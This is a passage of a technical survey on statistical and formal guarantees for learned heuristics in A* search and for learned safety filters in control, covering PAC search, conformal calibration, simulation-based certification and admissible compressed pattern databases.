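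### Only the states on an optimal path count

At a rate of 2×10⁻⁵, a search that looks up a million states meets about 20 overestimates on average. But in A* with reopening, only overestimates on an optimal path can make the answer worse. If that path has 18 states, the probability that it contains an overestimate is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual states:

18 × 2×10⁻⁵ = 3.6×10⁻⁴.

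At most about 4 searches in 10,000 would then return a path that is too long. This follows from the union bound, which holds even if errors at neighbouring states are related.

The search explores states with low estimates more often, but this cannot raise this probability, because the problem alone determines which states lie on an optimal path. A safety filter lacks this protection because every state the system passes through matters, and the controller's choices affect which states those are. A filter that checks ten states a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so at the same error rate it would average 0.72 overestimates an hour.

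### Why path states can have more errors

The rate of 2×10⁻⁵ is an average over the whole table, and the states on a path are not a random sample of the table. One move changes a table entry by at most 1, so a solution that starts at an entry of 9 must pass through 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. At least four of its 18 states therefore have entries between 1 and 4. Only 0.0065% of the table's entries are that low.

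Suppose the network were too high on all 2,455 entries with the value 3 and on no others. Its error rate over the table would be about 5×10⁻⁶, a quarter of the measured rate, and the sum above would put the failure rate at less than 1 in 10,000 searches. But every solution that starts from a higher entry would pass through one of these entries. This close to the goal, the entry often equals the true distance, so many of these errors would also overestimate the true distance.

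A better calculation uses a separate error rate for each distance from the goal and adds up the rates along the path. This can still be wrong if the states on optimal paths differ from others at the same distance. Checking the states along known optimal solutions avoids this problem. If a check of 7,500 random cubes found no overestimates on their optimal paths, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 4 in 10,000 cubes would have one. At about 2.2 seconds per cube, an exact solver could find these paths in less than five hours.

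### Likely-admissible heuristics

Ernandes and Gori introduced *likely-admissible* heuristics in 2004, which satisfy h(s) ≤ h*(s) with probability α at each state. They give α^d as a lower bound on the probability that A* returns an optimal solution, where d is the number of moves in an optimal path. With α = 0.95 and 53 moves, about the average for the standard 15-puzzle tests, the bound is only 7%. Raising it to 95% would require an α of about 0.999.

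The formula multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that errors at different states are independent, or at least that a sound estimate at one state does not make an error at another more likely. The union bound doesn't need this assumption, but it gives no promise here because 53 × 5% is more than 100%. Stern, Felner and Holte (2011), in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, object that nobody knows d until the problem is solved optimally. But when every move counts equally, any solution's length is at least d, so a program can use that length instead and report a slightly weaker promise.

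It is less clear what α means. Once training is over, a network's estimate for a given state is either too high or not. A probability of 95% must come from drawing states at random or from a statistical model of the network's errors. Marom and Rosman use a statistical model. Their network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each state, and they treat the true cost as normally distributed around m. The heuristic is the value that the true cost exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.95, this is

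h(s) = m − 1.64σ.

A state with m = 40 and σ = 2 gets an estimate of 36.7, while one with m = 10 and σ = 0.5 gets 9.2.

The variance σ² has two parts. One is the scatter in the training costs that the network's inputs do not explain. The other reflects how unfamiliar the state is. To measure unfamiliarity, the program runs a second network, which has random weights instead of fixed ones, 100 times on the same state. The less familiar the state, the more the outputs vary. The program also uses this variation to choose its training problems, by walking backwards from the goal until it reaches an unfamiliar state. In a short training run, networks trained this way solved 60.6% of test puzzles, compared with 51.4% for the best schedule of fixed walk lengths.

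Marom and Rosman tested the heuristic on four kinds of problem. The table compares the results for α = 0.95 with the formula, using the average length of the optimal solutions.

| Problem | Average optimal length | Formula's minimum | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 puzzle | 53 | 7% | 67.8% |
| 24 puzzle | 101 | 0.6% | 28.8% |
| Sorting 24 pancakes | 23 | 31% | 76.0% |
| Stacking 15 blocks | 22 | 33% | 99.6% |

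The results are far above the formula's minimum, probably because overestimates cluster on the same paths and many are harmless. But they do not confirm that 95% of the estimates were admissible, because even with α = 0.5, where the formula's minimum is about 1 in 10¹⁶, the search solved 52.3% of the 15-puzzles optimally. Marom and Rosman did not report how often the estimates exceeded the true costs.

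Several shortcuts also make α less meaningful. The training solutions were not always optimal, so Marom and Rosman acknowledge that the heuristic is not formally likely-admissible. In the final tests, they left out the part of σ that measures unfamiliarity, assuming it was negligible everywhere. On the 15 puzzle, the arrangement of the tiles determines the cost exactly, so there is no scatter to measure. Marom and Rosman created some by randomly switching off 2.5% of the network's hidden units during training, so σ depends partly on that choice.

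The learned heuristic sometimes saved little time. With α = 0.95, it solved a 15 puzzle in 74.6 seconds on average, compared with 80.7 seconds for Manhattan distance, which is admissible. Lowering α to 0.9 cut the time to 26.7 seconds and still gave optimal solutions for 65.2% of the puzzles. On the pancake problems, a hand-derived heuristic found every shortest solution after generating about 49,000 states on average, compared with 104 million for the learned one.

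### Probably approximately correct search

A guarantee can also cover the whole search without using an error rate per state. Stern, Felner and Holte define a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) search as one that returns a solution of cost at most (1 + ε)C* with probability above 1 − δ, where C* is the cost of the best solution. The probability is over problems drawn at random from a stated source. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the solution to a randomly drawn problem must have a more than 95% chance of costing at most 10% more than the best one.

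Their main method starts by solving a sample of problems optimally and recording the ratio h*(s)/h(s) at each starting state. Let q be a value that only a share δ of these ratios fall below. On a new problem, the program runs a search that keeps finding better solutions, and stops when the cost U of the best one satisfies

U ≤ (1 + ε) · q · h(s).

In their example, ε and δ are both 0.1 and h(s) is 50. Slightly under 10% of the ratios in a sample of 1,000 15 puzzles were below 1.09, so the program can stop with a solution of cost 1.1 × 1.09 × 50, or about 60, but has to continue if its solution has a cost of 70.

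If the returned solution breaks the promise, then U > (1 + ε)h*(s). Together with the stopping rule, this gives h*(s) < q·h(s), which is true for only a share δ of problems. This argument does not depend on how the search found the solution, so a network can guide the search in any way. *Search-aware Conditions for Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search* (Stern, Felner and Holte, 2012) notes that the heuristic in the ratio can also be inadmissible. If a network often overestimates, q falls below 1.

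The method needs optimal solutions for the sample, and new problems must come from the same source. The sample must also be large enough for the chosen δ. With 1,000 problems and δ = 0.1, the true failure rate could easily be 12% because of random variation in the sample. With δ = 0.001, q depends on a single problem. Conformal prediction uses a similar sample but corrects for its size. The guarantee is an average over all problems. If 5% of problems belong to a class on which the network's estimates are far too high, the program can fail on all of them and still be right 95% of the time.

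The 2011 tests ran Anytime Weighted A*, which keeps improving its solution after finding the first one, on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle. The table shows the average number of states explored.

| Cost limit (1 + ε) | Certain, weight equal to the limit | Higher weight | Certain, higher weight | 95% confidence, higher weight | 80% confidence, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9,369 | 1.25 | 23,165 | 20,619 | 14,761 |
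| 1.25 | 1,865 | 1.5 | 7,079 | 1,786 | 1,257 |
| 1.5 | 993 | 2 | 782 | 603 | 566 |

For a limit of 1.25, a search with a weight of 1.5 and 95% confidence did about 4% less work than a search with a weight of 1.25, which gives the same limit with certainty after 1,865 states. At the weight of 1.5, accepting 95% confidence instead of certainty cut the work by a factor of four. For a limit of 1.1, the certain search with the lower weight was faster than either probabilistic one. When the user wanted the shortest solution, 95% confidence saved almost nothing. *Probably bounded suboptimal heuristic search* (Stern, Dreiman and Valenzano, 2019) reports a later comparison in which probabilistic searches were often faster than a leading search whose limit is certain.

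### Using what the search has learned

The ratio rule can stop the search only when it finds a better solution. The 2012 paper adds two rules that can stop it at other times. One uses f_min, the search's proven lower bound on the optimal cost, to rule out low ratios, and stops the search when the remaining ratios that would break the promise make up less than δ of the sample.

This rule lacks the protection of the original one. Suppose every problem has h(s) = 50, the true cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 69, and the user wants the shortest solution with δ = 0.1. If the search has found a solution that is one move too long and its lower bound has reached the true cost, the solution can only be too long if the cost equals that bound. That value makes up 5% of the sample, which is below the 10% that δ allows, so the search stops with the wrong answer. This could happen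 on every problem, because the lower bound depends on the true cost. In the paper's tests on the 15 puzzle, however, the success rate was always above the required confidence.

Under the other rule, the program estimates, for each state n on the open list, the probability P(n) that a path through n is short enough to break the promise. It stops when the product of 1 − P(n) over all these states is at least 1 − δ. If 1,000 open states each have a probability of 0.01%, the product is about 90%. Pearl and Kim proposed a weaker test in 1982, which requires only that each open state's probability be at most δ. Two independent states with probabilities of 10% would pass that test for δ = 0.1, although the chance that at least one of them has such a path is 19%.

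With a cost limit of 1.1, a weight of 1.2 and 95% confidence, the original rule stopped after 9,697 states, the lower-bound rule after 6,165 and the open-list rule after 3,857. The open-list rule again depends on error rates for individual states, and the search influences which states are on the list. Because ratios near the goal also differ from those at typical starting states, the researchers used a separate sample for each range of h, taken from random walks back from the goal. They also assumed that the events for different open states are not negatively correlated.

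### How many training problems are enough

Sakaue and Oki study how many training problems it takes before the average result on them is a reliable guide to new problems. Their bound covers every heuristic in a family at once, including one that training selected because it did well on those problems. Let H be the largest possible loss on a problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training average and the true average differ by at most ε for every heuristic in the family, if the number of independently drawn training problems is at least a constant times

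(H/ε)² · ( P · log(H/ε) + log(1/δ) ).

P is the pseudo-dimension, the largest number of problems on which the family can produce every combination of results above and below some chosen thresholds. If a family can produce any pattern of successes and failures on 100 problems, then P is at least 100, and a perfect score on those problems may show only that training fitted them. Sakaue and Oki constructed small problems and could make A* fail on any chosen subset of them. This proves that P grows at least in proportion to the number of states n when each state has its own adjustable estimate.

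Futuhi and Sturtevant replace n with m, the number of table entries, or with the size of the network. The table below gives these bounds for the Rubik's Cube, where n = 4.33×10¹⁹ and m = 511 million. The seven-edge network has about 1.9 million weights, and the calculation assumes ten layers, 5,000 units and a million states per search, with ε set to one move, δ to 0.05 and the unknown constants to 1. H is 10 because the network's output is at most 11 and every state except the goal is at least one move away.

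| What training can adjust | P grows like | Training problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each state, any step costs | n² log n | 2×10⁴³ |
| A value for each state, equal step costs | n log n | 5×10²³ |
| A value for each table entry | m log n | 5×10¹² |
| The weights of a network | weights × layers × log(units), plus smaller terms | 5×10¹⁰ |

In the first two rows, the number of training problems required exceeds the number of cube states. Futuhi and Sturtevant assume a fixed graph and a fixed goal, so each starting state is one problem, and solving every problem once would take less work than solving the required number. Sakaue and Oki allow step costs to change between problems, so even a small map can produce many different problems. For a map with 100 places and equal step costs, the same calculation gives about 100,000 training problems, which is feasible.

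Even the 50 billion problems needed for the network are impractical. Measuring the loss on each problem requires an optimal solution, and at 2.2 seconds each this would take about 3,000 years. The resulting promise would also be weak, because an average loss within one move of the training average still allows every new solution to be one move too long. Futuhi and Sturtevant did find that, for the corner table, the gap between training and new problems shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N training problems, as the bound predicts, but the bound itself is still too large to use.

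Someone who already has a trained network needs far fewer problems. If the test problems played no part in training or choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number needed for the same one-move accuracy:

(H²/2ε²) · ln(1/δ) = 50 × 3.0 = 150.

The network's size does not appear because the test concerns one fixed network, not every network that training could have produced. If 300 such problems were all solved optimally, the 3/N rule would also put the failure rate itself below about 1%.

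## Conformal bounds and when search breaks them

Solved problems can be used both to test a finished network and to set the margin that a program subtracts from the network's estimates, with a stated chance that the corrected estimate is still too high. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the 1990s, can set this margin for any network and any pattern of errors, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the solved ones. A search often breaks that condition because it does not pick its states at random.

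### Setting the margin

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, describe it for a lower bound:

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of n calibration cases, compute a score, the estimate minus the true value.
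3. Choose a failure rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it q.
4. Subtract q from the estimate for each new case.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th score is 1.8 moves, an estimate of 12 becomes a bound of 10.2. A negative q would mean the network nearly always underestimates, and subtracting it would raise the estimates. Tabbara and colleagues replace negative scores with zero, so their correction never raises an estimate.

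The proof needs only exchangeability, which Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, define as every ordering of the cases being equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that when the new case's unknown score is ranked with the 999 known ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The bound fails only if the new score is above q, and then at least 990 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is 991 or more. Only ten of the 1,000 ranks are that high, so the probability of failure is at most 10/1,000 = 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

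For α = 0.01, calibration needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, and no finite margin is large enough. With exactly 99, q is the largest score. Sahay also uses the largest score, from a set of 10,000. If it used true costs instead of scramble lengths, that margin would have a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,001 for states from the same source.

The 1% failure rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the rate for a particular set of 999 may be somewhat higher or lower. Tabbara and colleagues give the distribution of this rate, which here has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty gives a margin that fails on more than 1.57% of new cases. Using the 995th score instead of the 990th gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

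Shafer and Vovk also stress that the probability applies to the procedure before anyone sees the data. If the corrected estimate for a puzzle is 12 moves but someone already has a 10-move solution, the bound is certainly wrong, even though the procedure is right 99% of the time.

### States that the promise does not cover

A method with a 1% failure rate over random states can fail more often at particular states. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that no method can guarantee much at each state without assumptions about the errors. Their theorem applies to states that a random draw has zero probability of hitting exactly, such as one precise position and speed of a car. If the possible values have a finite range, a method that guarantees a failure rate of at most α at each such state must, on average, leave at least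 1 − α of that range in its set of plausible values. For a safety value between −1 and +1 and α = 0.01, the lower bound at such a state would average no more than −0.98, so a safety filter using it would almost always brake.

A program can still calibrate separately for each class of states, such as problems with one key and problems with two. The proof then holds within each class, but each class needs at least 99 calibration cases of its own for α = 0.01.

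The 1% chance of failure applies to a single state, not to all the states in a run together. For a solution with 18 states, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of at least one failure is at most 18%. Reducing this limit to 1% requires α = 0.01/18, and so at least 1,799 calibration states, which must also come from solution paths.

A conformal guarantee weakens most when a search selects the manoeuvre. In the earlier example, a planner compares 100 manoeuvres with the same true safety value, and its critic has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A margin calibrated on random manoeuvres with α = 0.01 would be about 0.12. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, which has the largest of the 100 errors because the true values are equal (the optimizer's curse). That error exceeds the margin with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, even though the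 bound holds for 99% of random manoeuvres.

### Calibrating on whole problems

For A*, the solution is to make each calibration case a whole problem. Futuhi and Sturtevant proved that A* with reopening loses no more than the largest overestimate on an optimal path. So solve n problems exactly, take one optimal path for each, and give the problem the score

R = max over states s between the start and the goal on that path of ( h(s) − h*(s) ).

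Let q be the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as before. On a new problem, the program searches with h(s) − q at every state except the goal, where the estimate stays at zero. If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, its score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the corrected estimates are never too high on the problem's optimal path, so A* returns a least-cost solution. For this to hold, the search must reopen states and not discard any state that can reach the goal.

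The search cannot affect this probability, because R depends only on the problem, the network and the rule for picking an optimal path, all of which are fixed before the search begins. The calibration therefore stays valid if the program changes how it breaks ties. If the program multiplies the corrected estimates by 1.5, the same argument guarantees a cost of at most 1.5 times the optimum with probability at least 1 − α.

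On puzzles where solution lengths differ by at least 2, the margin only has to bring the largest overestimate below 2. If q is 2.6 moves, a margin of 0.7 does this on 99% of problems. On the Rubik's Cube, where the search grows roughly ninefold with each move, using 0.7 instead of 2.6 could make the search about 65 times smaller. A user can also leave the network's estimates uncorrected and promise a solution at most q moves longer than the shortest one.

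A program that does not reopen states needs a different score. Subtracting a constant leaves the differences between neighbouring estimates unchanged, so the corrected heuristic may still be inconsistent, as Sahay notes. Sahay counted no reopenings on any of the test puzzles, but those searches were small. The safe score for each problem is the sum of the inconsistencies along an optimal path, leaving out the first step. The score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ then limits the loss of the uncorrected search.

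All these guarantees require solving the calibration problems exactly. Solving 999 random cubes would take about 37 minutes at 2.2 seconds each. The same number of 24 puzzle problems, at an average of 70 minutes each, would take 49 days on one machine. The minimum of 99 problems would take about five days, but the margin would depend on the worst problem alone. For the 35 puzzle, calibration is impossible without a practical exact solver, and scores from smaller puzzles are not a substitute because the problems are not exchangeable. The method therefore suits someone who can already solve a few hundred typical problems slowly and expects to solve many thousands more.

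The ratio rule of Stern, Felner and Holte needs the same small correction for sample size. With 1,000 solved problems and δ = 0.1, q should be the 100th smallest ratio, because a new problem's ratio is then below q with probability at most 100/1,001.

### Certifying safety values by simulation

Calibration takes less computation in control because it doesn't require the true safety value. If a simulated run from a state avoids the failure set, that proves the state is safe in the simulator over the length of the run. If the run fails, the state may still be safe under a better controller, so counting it as unsafe errs on the side of caution.

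Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this to check DeepReach, the method that trains a network to satisfy the equation for the safety value. They pick a threshold and treat every state with a learned value above it as a candidate for the safe set. They draw N of these states at random, simulate the learned safety controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. The failure rate in the set is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

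Σ (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, the formula gives the 3/N rule. Lin and Bansal derived it from scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on every possible case with the same condition on randomly drawn cases. They also derived it from conformal prediction, and proved that split conformal prediction in general reduces to a scenario problem. The certificate is therefore the same under either name.

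The main example has three vehicles that must not collide, described by nine variables. An earlier scenario method allowed no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force the threshold up and shrink the safe set. It certified 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing some failures raised the certified share to 81% but lowered the safety level to 99.974%. The larger set may contain 26 times the share of unsafe states. Whether it is worth the added risk depends on how often the vehicles start from such states and how serious a collision would be.

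Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which also makes it harmless to try many thresholds. Each threshold has a chance β of being falsely certified, so the chance of any false certificate in a million attempts is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

To certify more states, they retrained the network on the results of simulated runs, giving errors in the safe direction a thousandth of the usual weight. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) instead improves the training from the start. Its model predictive control simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. The network learns from the resulting values as well as from the safety equation. The final stage of training multiplies the penalty by 100 for unsafe states that the network marks as safe, and scales it by how safe the network rates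 them.

| System | Variables | Certified safety level | Certified volume, plain DeepReach | Certified volume, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles (Lin and Bansal) | 9 | 99.99% | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing (Lin and Bansal) | 6 | 99.99% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones (Lin and Bansal) | 6 | 99.99% | 0% | 19% |
| Vertical drone (Feng and colleagues) | 2, plus motor strength | 99.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
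| Quadrotor near a pillar (Feng and colleagues) | 13 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Small racing car (Feng and colleagues) | 7 | 99.9% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Linked system with one leader (Feng and colleagues) | 40 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 97.1% |

Volumes are shares of the state space, except in the last row, where they are shares of the true set. For the rockets and the linked system, the certified states are those from which the system reaches its target. The vertical drone's exact safe volume is 26.2%, so the improved network recovered nearly all of it.

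When the network is poor, a conformal procedure can fail to certify any states. The plain network for the vertical drone marked far too many states as safe, and no threshold gave a set that met the required level. The procedure gave no false guarantee, but the certified volume was zero. The improved method can fail in the same way. For the racing car, it certified a volume of 76.3% when the control simulations started from 300,000 states, but zero when they started from 150,000. Learning from the simulated values alone also gave zero for the vertical drone and the car, even though the drone's network had about ten million examples.

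The certificate applies only to running the learned safety controller for a fixed time, which was one second for the racing car, from a state drawn at random from the certified set. Feng and colleagues also used the car's safety values to correct an unsafe driving program. The car left the track in all 30 runs without the correction, after 36 metres on average, but completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision when the correction was used. This is good evidence that the values are useful, but the certificate does not cover those runs, because another program was also steering and the car's later states depended on its earlier driving instead of being drawn at random. By themselves, 30 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10%.

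The unsafe states may also lie close together. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes a set that contains most of the probability from one that is accurate everywhere, and looks for conditions on the system under which the first implies the second. Without such conditions, the 0.026% of unsafe states in the three-vehicle example could all belong to one kind of encounter. If traffic often produced that encounter, the failure rate on the road would be much higher than 0.026%.

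### ReCORS and errors in predicted movement

DeepReach assumes known equations of motion. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS for systems where those equations are unknown. A network learns to predict the next state, and conformal prediction bounds the error of that prediction instead of the error of a safety value. From a given start, ReCORS predicts K steps ahead and surrounds each predicted state with a region large enough to contain the likely error. A start passes if every state in every region is safe.

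Ma and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the whole run and calibrate on 1,000 recorded runs. One version divides the 10% equally among the steps. With 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, and its margin is the 999th smallest of the 1,000 errors at that step. With more than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite margin. The other version gives each run one score, the largest weighted error at any step, so it doesn't need to divide the 10%. The two versions gave nearly the same results in most tests.

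ReCORS then checks 2,000 new starts. If a share v of them pass, its lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2 × 2,000) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ), with δ = 0.05.

Even if every start passes, this comes to 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. A higher promise would need a smaller α.

The formula also assumes that the prediction regions are reliable at each starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts, and the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues rules out a useful guarantee at each start without further assumptions. With the average guarantee, the 10% of predictions that fail could all occur on starts that passed, so we have to subtract 10 percentage points from the pass rate instead of multiplying it by 90%. Before the factor for δ, this lowers the result from 87.3% to 87% if 97% of starts pass, and from 45% to 40% if half pass.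 The flaw therefore matters little where ReCORS does well.

Ma and colleagues tested seven tasks and measured how long each controller stays verifiably safe, rather than a safe volume. When balancing a pole on a cart, the ReCORS controller had a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five other training methods gave a useful guarantee beyond one second. Some of the other methods matched ReCORS on the drone tasks, but their drones had learned to hover near the start and earned almost no reward. ReCORS trained its controller partly to make the prediction regions small and safe, which probably explains much of its advantage.

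### When the correction changes which states arise

Calibrating a safety filter changes which states it later evaluates. Tabbara and colleagues first collect runs with an uncorrected filter, which hands control to the learned safety controller when the estimate reaches zero. They take one state from each run, since states from the same run are related, and use these states to compute the margin q. The corrected filter intervenes earlier, when the estimate reaches q. The system then follows different routes, and they acknowledge that the new states may not be exchangeable with the calibration states.

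Their solution is to calibrate again with the finished filter, running it from fresh random states and scoring each whole run by its lowest distance from failure. With 999 runs and α = 0.01, the tenth-lowest of these distances is a lower bound for the next run. If it is positive, the next run avoids failure with probability at least 99%. Scoring whole runs in control corresponds to scoring whole problems in search. The guarantee requires calibration runs to be as long as those in real use and to start from states drawn from the same distribution. Any later change to the filter requires another calibration.

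*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) certifies additional states while a racing drone is flying. The program starts with a set certified in advance. When the drone is outside that set, the program draws random states from a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge and simulates the learned controller from each. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the state it started from and tries again with new samples. It accepts the ball when every run in a batch succeeds.

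Repeated attempts give a bad ball more chances to pass by luck. Smith and colleagues certify the final batch by itself and leave certifying the whole procedure to future work. Each batch is new and the ball's size is fixed before sampling, so if one attempt wrongly passes with probability at most β, the probability that any of M attempts does is at most Mβ. With β = 0.001 and ten attempts, this limit is 1% for each new ball, and a flight may need many balls.

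The certificate for the set computed in advance has a larger gap. The proof bounds the prediction error at each time step with failure rate ε, but then uses the same ε for the whole run. Over 20 steps, the union bound only guarantees a failure rate of at most 20ε. Calibrating on the largest error in each run would avoid this increase.

### Reweighting and selecting calibration cases

If the mix of cases changes, the failure rate can rise even though each type of case stays the same. Suppose 90% of the calibration problems need one key and 10% need two. If the margin fails on 0.1% of one-key problems and 9.1% of two-key problems, it fails on 1% overall.

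| Share of two-key problems in use | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 9.1% |

If no kind of case is more than five times as common in use as in calibration, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold. For a kind of case that never appeared in calibration, the failure rate could be as high as 100%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change of this sort. It weights each calibration score by how common such cases are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. For an even mix of one-key and two-key problems, the weights are 0.56 and 5. The margin is the lowest score for which the higher scores and the new case together carry no more than a share α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. Uneven weights make the margin less stable, and 1,000 problems here provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted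 ones.

The method requires known weights and assumes that each input's true value has not changed, so it does not work for the car on the icy road.

Selection is easier to handle when a fixed rule treats each state separately. A program that uses the bound only for states with an estimate below 5 can calibrate on just the calibration states that meet the same condition, because those are exchangeable with the new state. A planner that picks the best of 100 manoeuvres compares them with one another, so its calibration must include the comparison. The program can run the planner on 999 random planning problems, find the true value of the manoeuvre chosen in each, and use the 990th score. In the example with equal true values, this would raise the margin from about 0.12 to 0.19. Subtracting the margin from every estimate does not change which manoeuvre wins, so the calibration remains valid,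 but a planner that compared 10,000 manoeuvres would need a new calibration.

The hardest case is feedback, where the calibration results influence which state comes next. The weight of a calibration case then depends on how likely the procedure would have been to choose it if it had swapped places with the new case. To compute this, the program must choose at random with known probabilities and repeat the procedure for each swap. A search that always takes the lowest estimate does not choose at random, so scoring whole runs is usually more practical.

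### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability by changing the margin as errors appear. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a safety filter called ACoFi. At each step, the margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the errors so far, and αₜ then changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

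where errₜ is 1 if the last bound was too high and 0 if it was not. With a target of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each correct bound raises it by 0.01. After too many errors, the margin becomes infinite and the filter hands control to the learned safety controller until αₜ recovers. Errors therefore cannot stay above one step in five for long. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the theorem limits the error rate to 37% over 100 steps and to 21.7% over 1,000, whatever states occur.

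This is a weak guarantee for a safety filter. It permits errors in a fifth of all steps, and those errors may cluster just before a wall. The program also has no true safety value to check against, so it compares each of the network's estimates with the network's own estimate one step later. If both are too high by the same amount, the measured error is almost zero.

Huriot and colleagues trained a filter on camera images of a simulated car moving at constant speed, then added random changes to the car's speed and steering. They compared ACoFi with a filter that intervenes at a fixed threshold. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, and "unsafe" means the learned safety value was below the threshold.

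| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Interventions, fixed threshold | Interventions, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi intervened more often in every row, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement. A harder navigation task gives better evidence because the two filters intervened about equally often. ACoFi still reduced unsafe steps per 1,000 from 140 to between 20 and 54, depending on α. With either filter, the car reached only about one goal per run, compared with six when no filter intervened.

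These experiments count steps that the network itself rates as unsafe, not how often the bounds exceeded the true safety values, so they do not show how far coverage fell when the car's movements changed. A tester could measure this by simulating the learned safety controller from the states reached under each kind of change and counting how often the result was worse than the bound.

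## Proving a bound by enumeration or formal verification

Statistical margins always permit some errors. Ruling them out requires verifying the bound for every state. A computer can check the states one at a time if there are at most a few hundred million. For larger problems, a solver can instead prove an inequality about every possible step, which implies the bound for every state.

### Lowering a network's output until no entry is too high

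Li and colleagues make their compressed copy of a pattern database admissible by using a network that gives a probability to each possible value. The program adds up these probabilities from the lowest value up and outputs the first value at which the total reaches a threshold q, so a lower q gives lower outputs. After training, the program finds, for each entry, the largest q at which the output does not exceed the entry. The smallest of these thresholds is safe for the whole table.

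Their example has two states from the 15 puzzle, with correct values of 9 and 1. (The values are apparently labels for steps of two moves, because the table stores the excess over Manhattan distance, which is always even.)

| | State with value 9 | State with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the network | 9: 0.99; 8: 1.03×10⁻⁴; 7: 2.07×10⁻¹⁸; 6: 3.98×10⁻²⁴ | 2: 0.99; 1: 1.63×10⁻¹⁸; 0: 3.86×10⁻³³ |
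| Output with q = 0.5 | 9 | 2 (too high) |
| Output with q = 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 2 (too high) |
| Output with q = 1.63×10⁻¹⁸ | 7 | 1 |

The network assigns 99% probability to a wrong value for the second state, so only a tiny threshold corrects it. The same threshold lowers the first state's output from 9 to 7, although the network's value for that state was correct.

The worst entry in the table therefore determines the threshold for all the others. *Learning Admissible Heuristics with Neural Networks* (Li, 2022), the thesis behind this work, reports results for higher thresholds. For a table covering tiles 1 to 7, q = 0.1 kept 99.3% of the entries admissible and overestimated the other 0.7%, or about 380,000 entries. The average output was 3.57, compared with 3.91 in the table. When the threshold was low enough to keep every entry admissible, the average output was only 1.79, although the two networks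 may have differed in size.

Another method trains a second network on the entries that the first one overestimates, and the program uses the lower of the two outputs. Adding a network can lower this minimum but never raise it, so repeating the process eventually removes every overestimate, provided that each new network corrects at least one. Two networks were enough even for tables with 519 million entries. Because the program checks every entry, it catches errors that all the networks share, which can go unnoticed with learned critics.

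A second network trained mostly on low entries tends to give low outputs everywhere. Li and colleagues counter this by adding training entries that the first network already handles safely and labelling them with the highest possible value. This raised the average output by 50% on the table for tiles 8 to 15.

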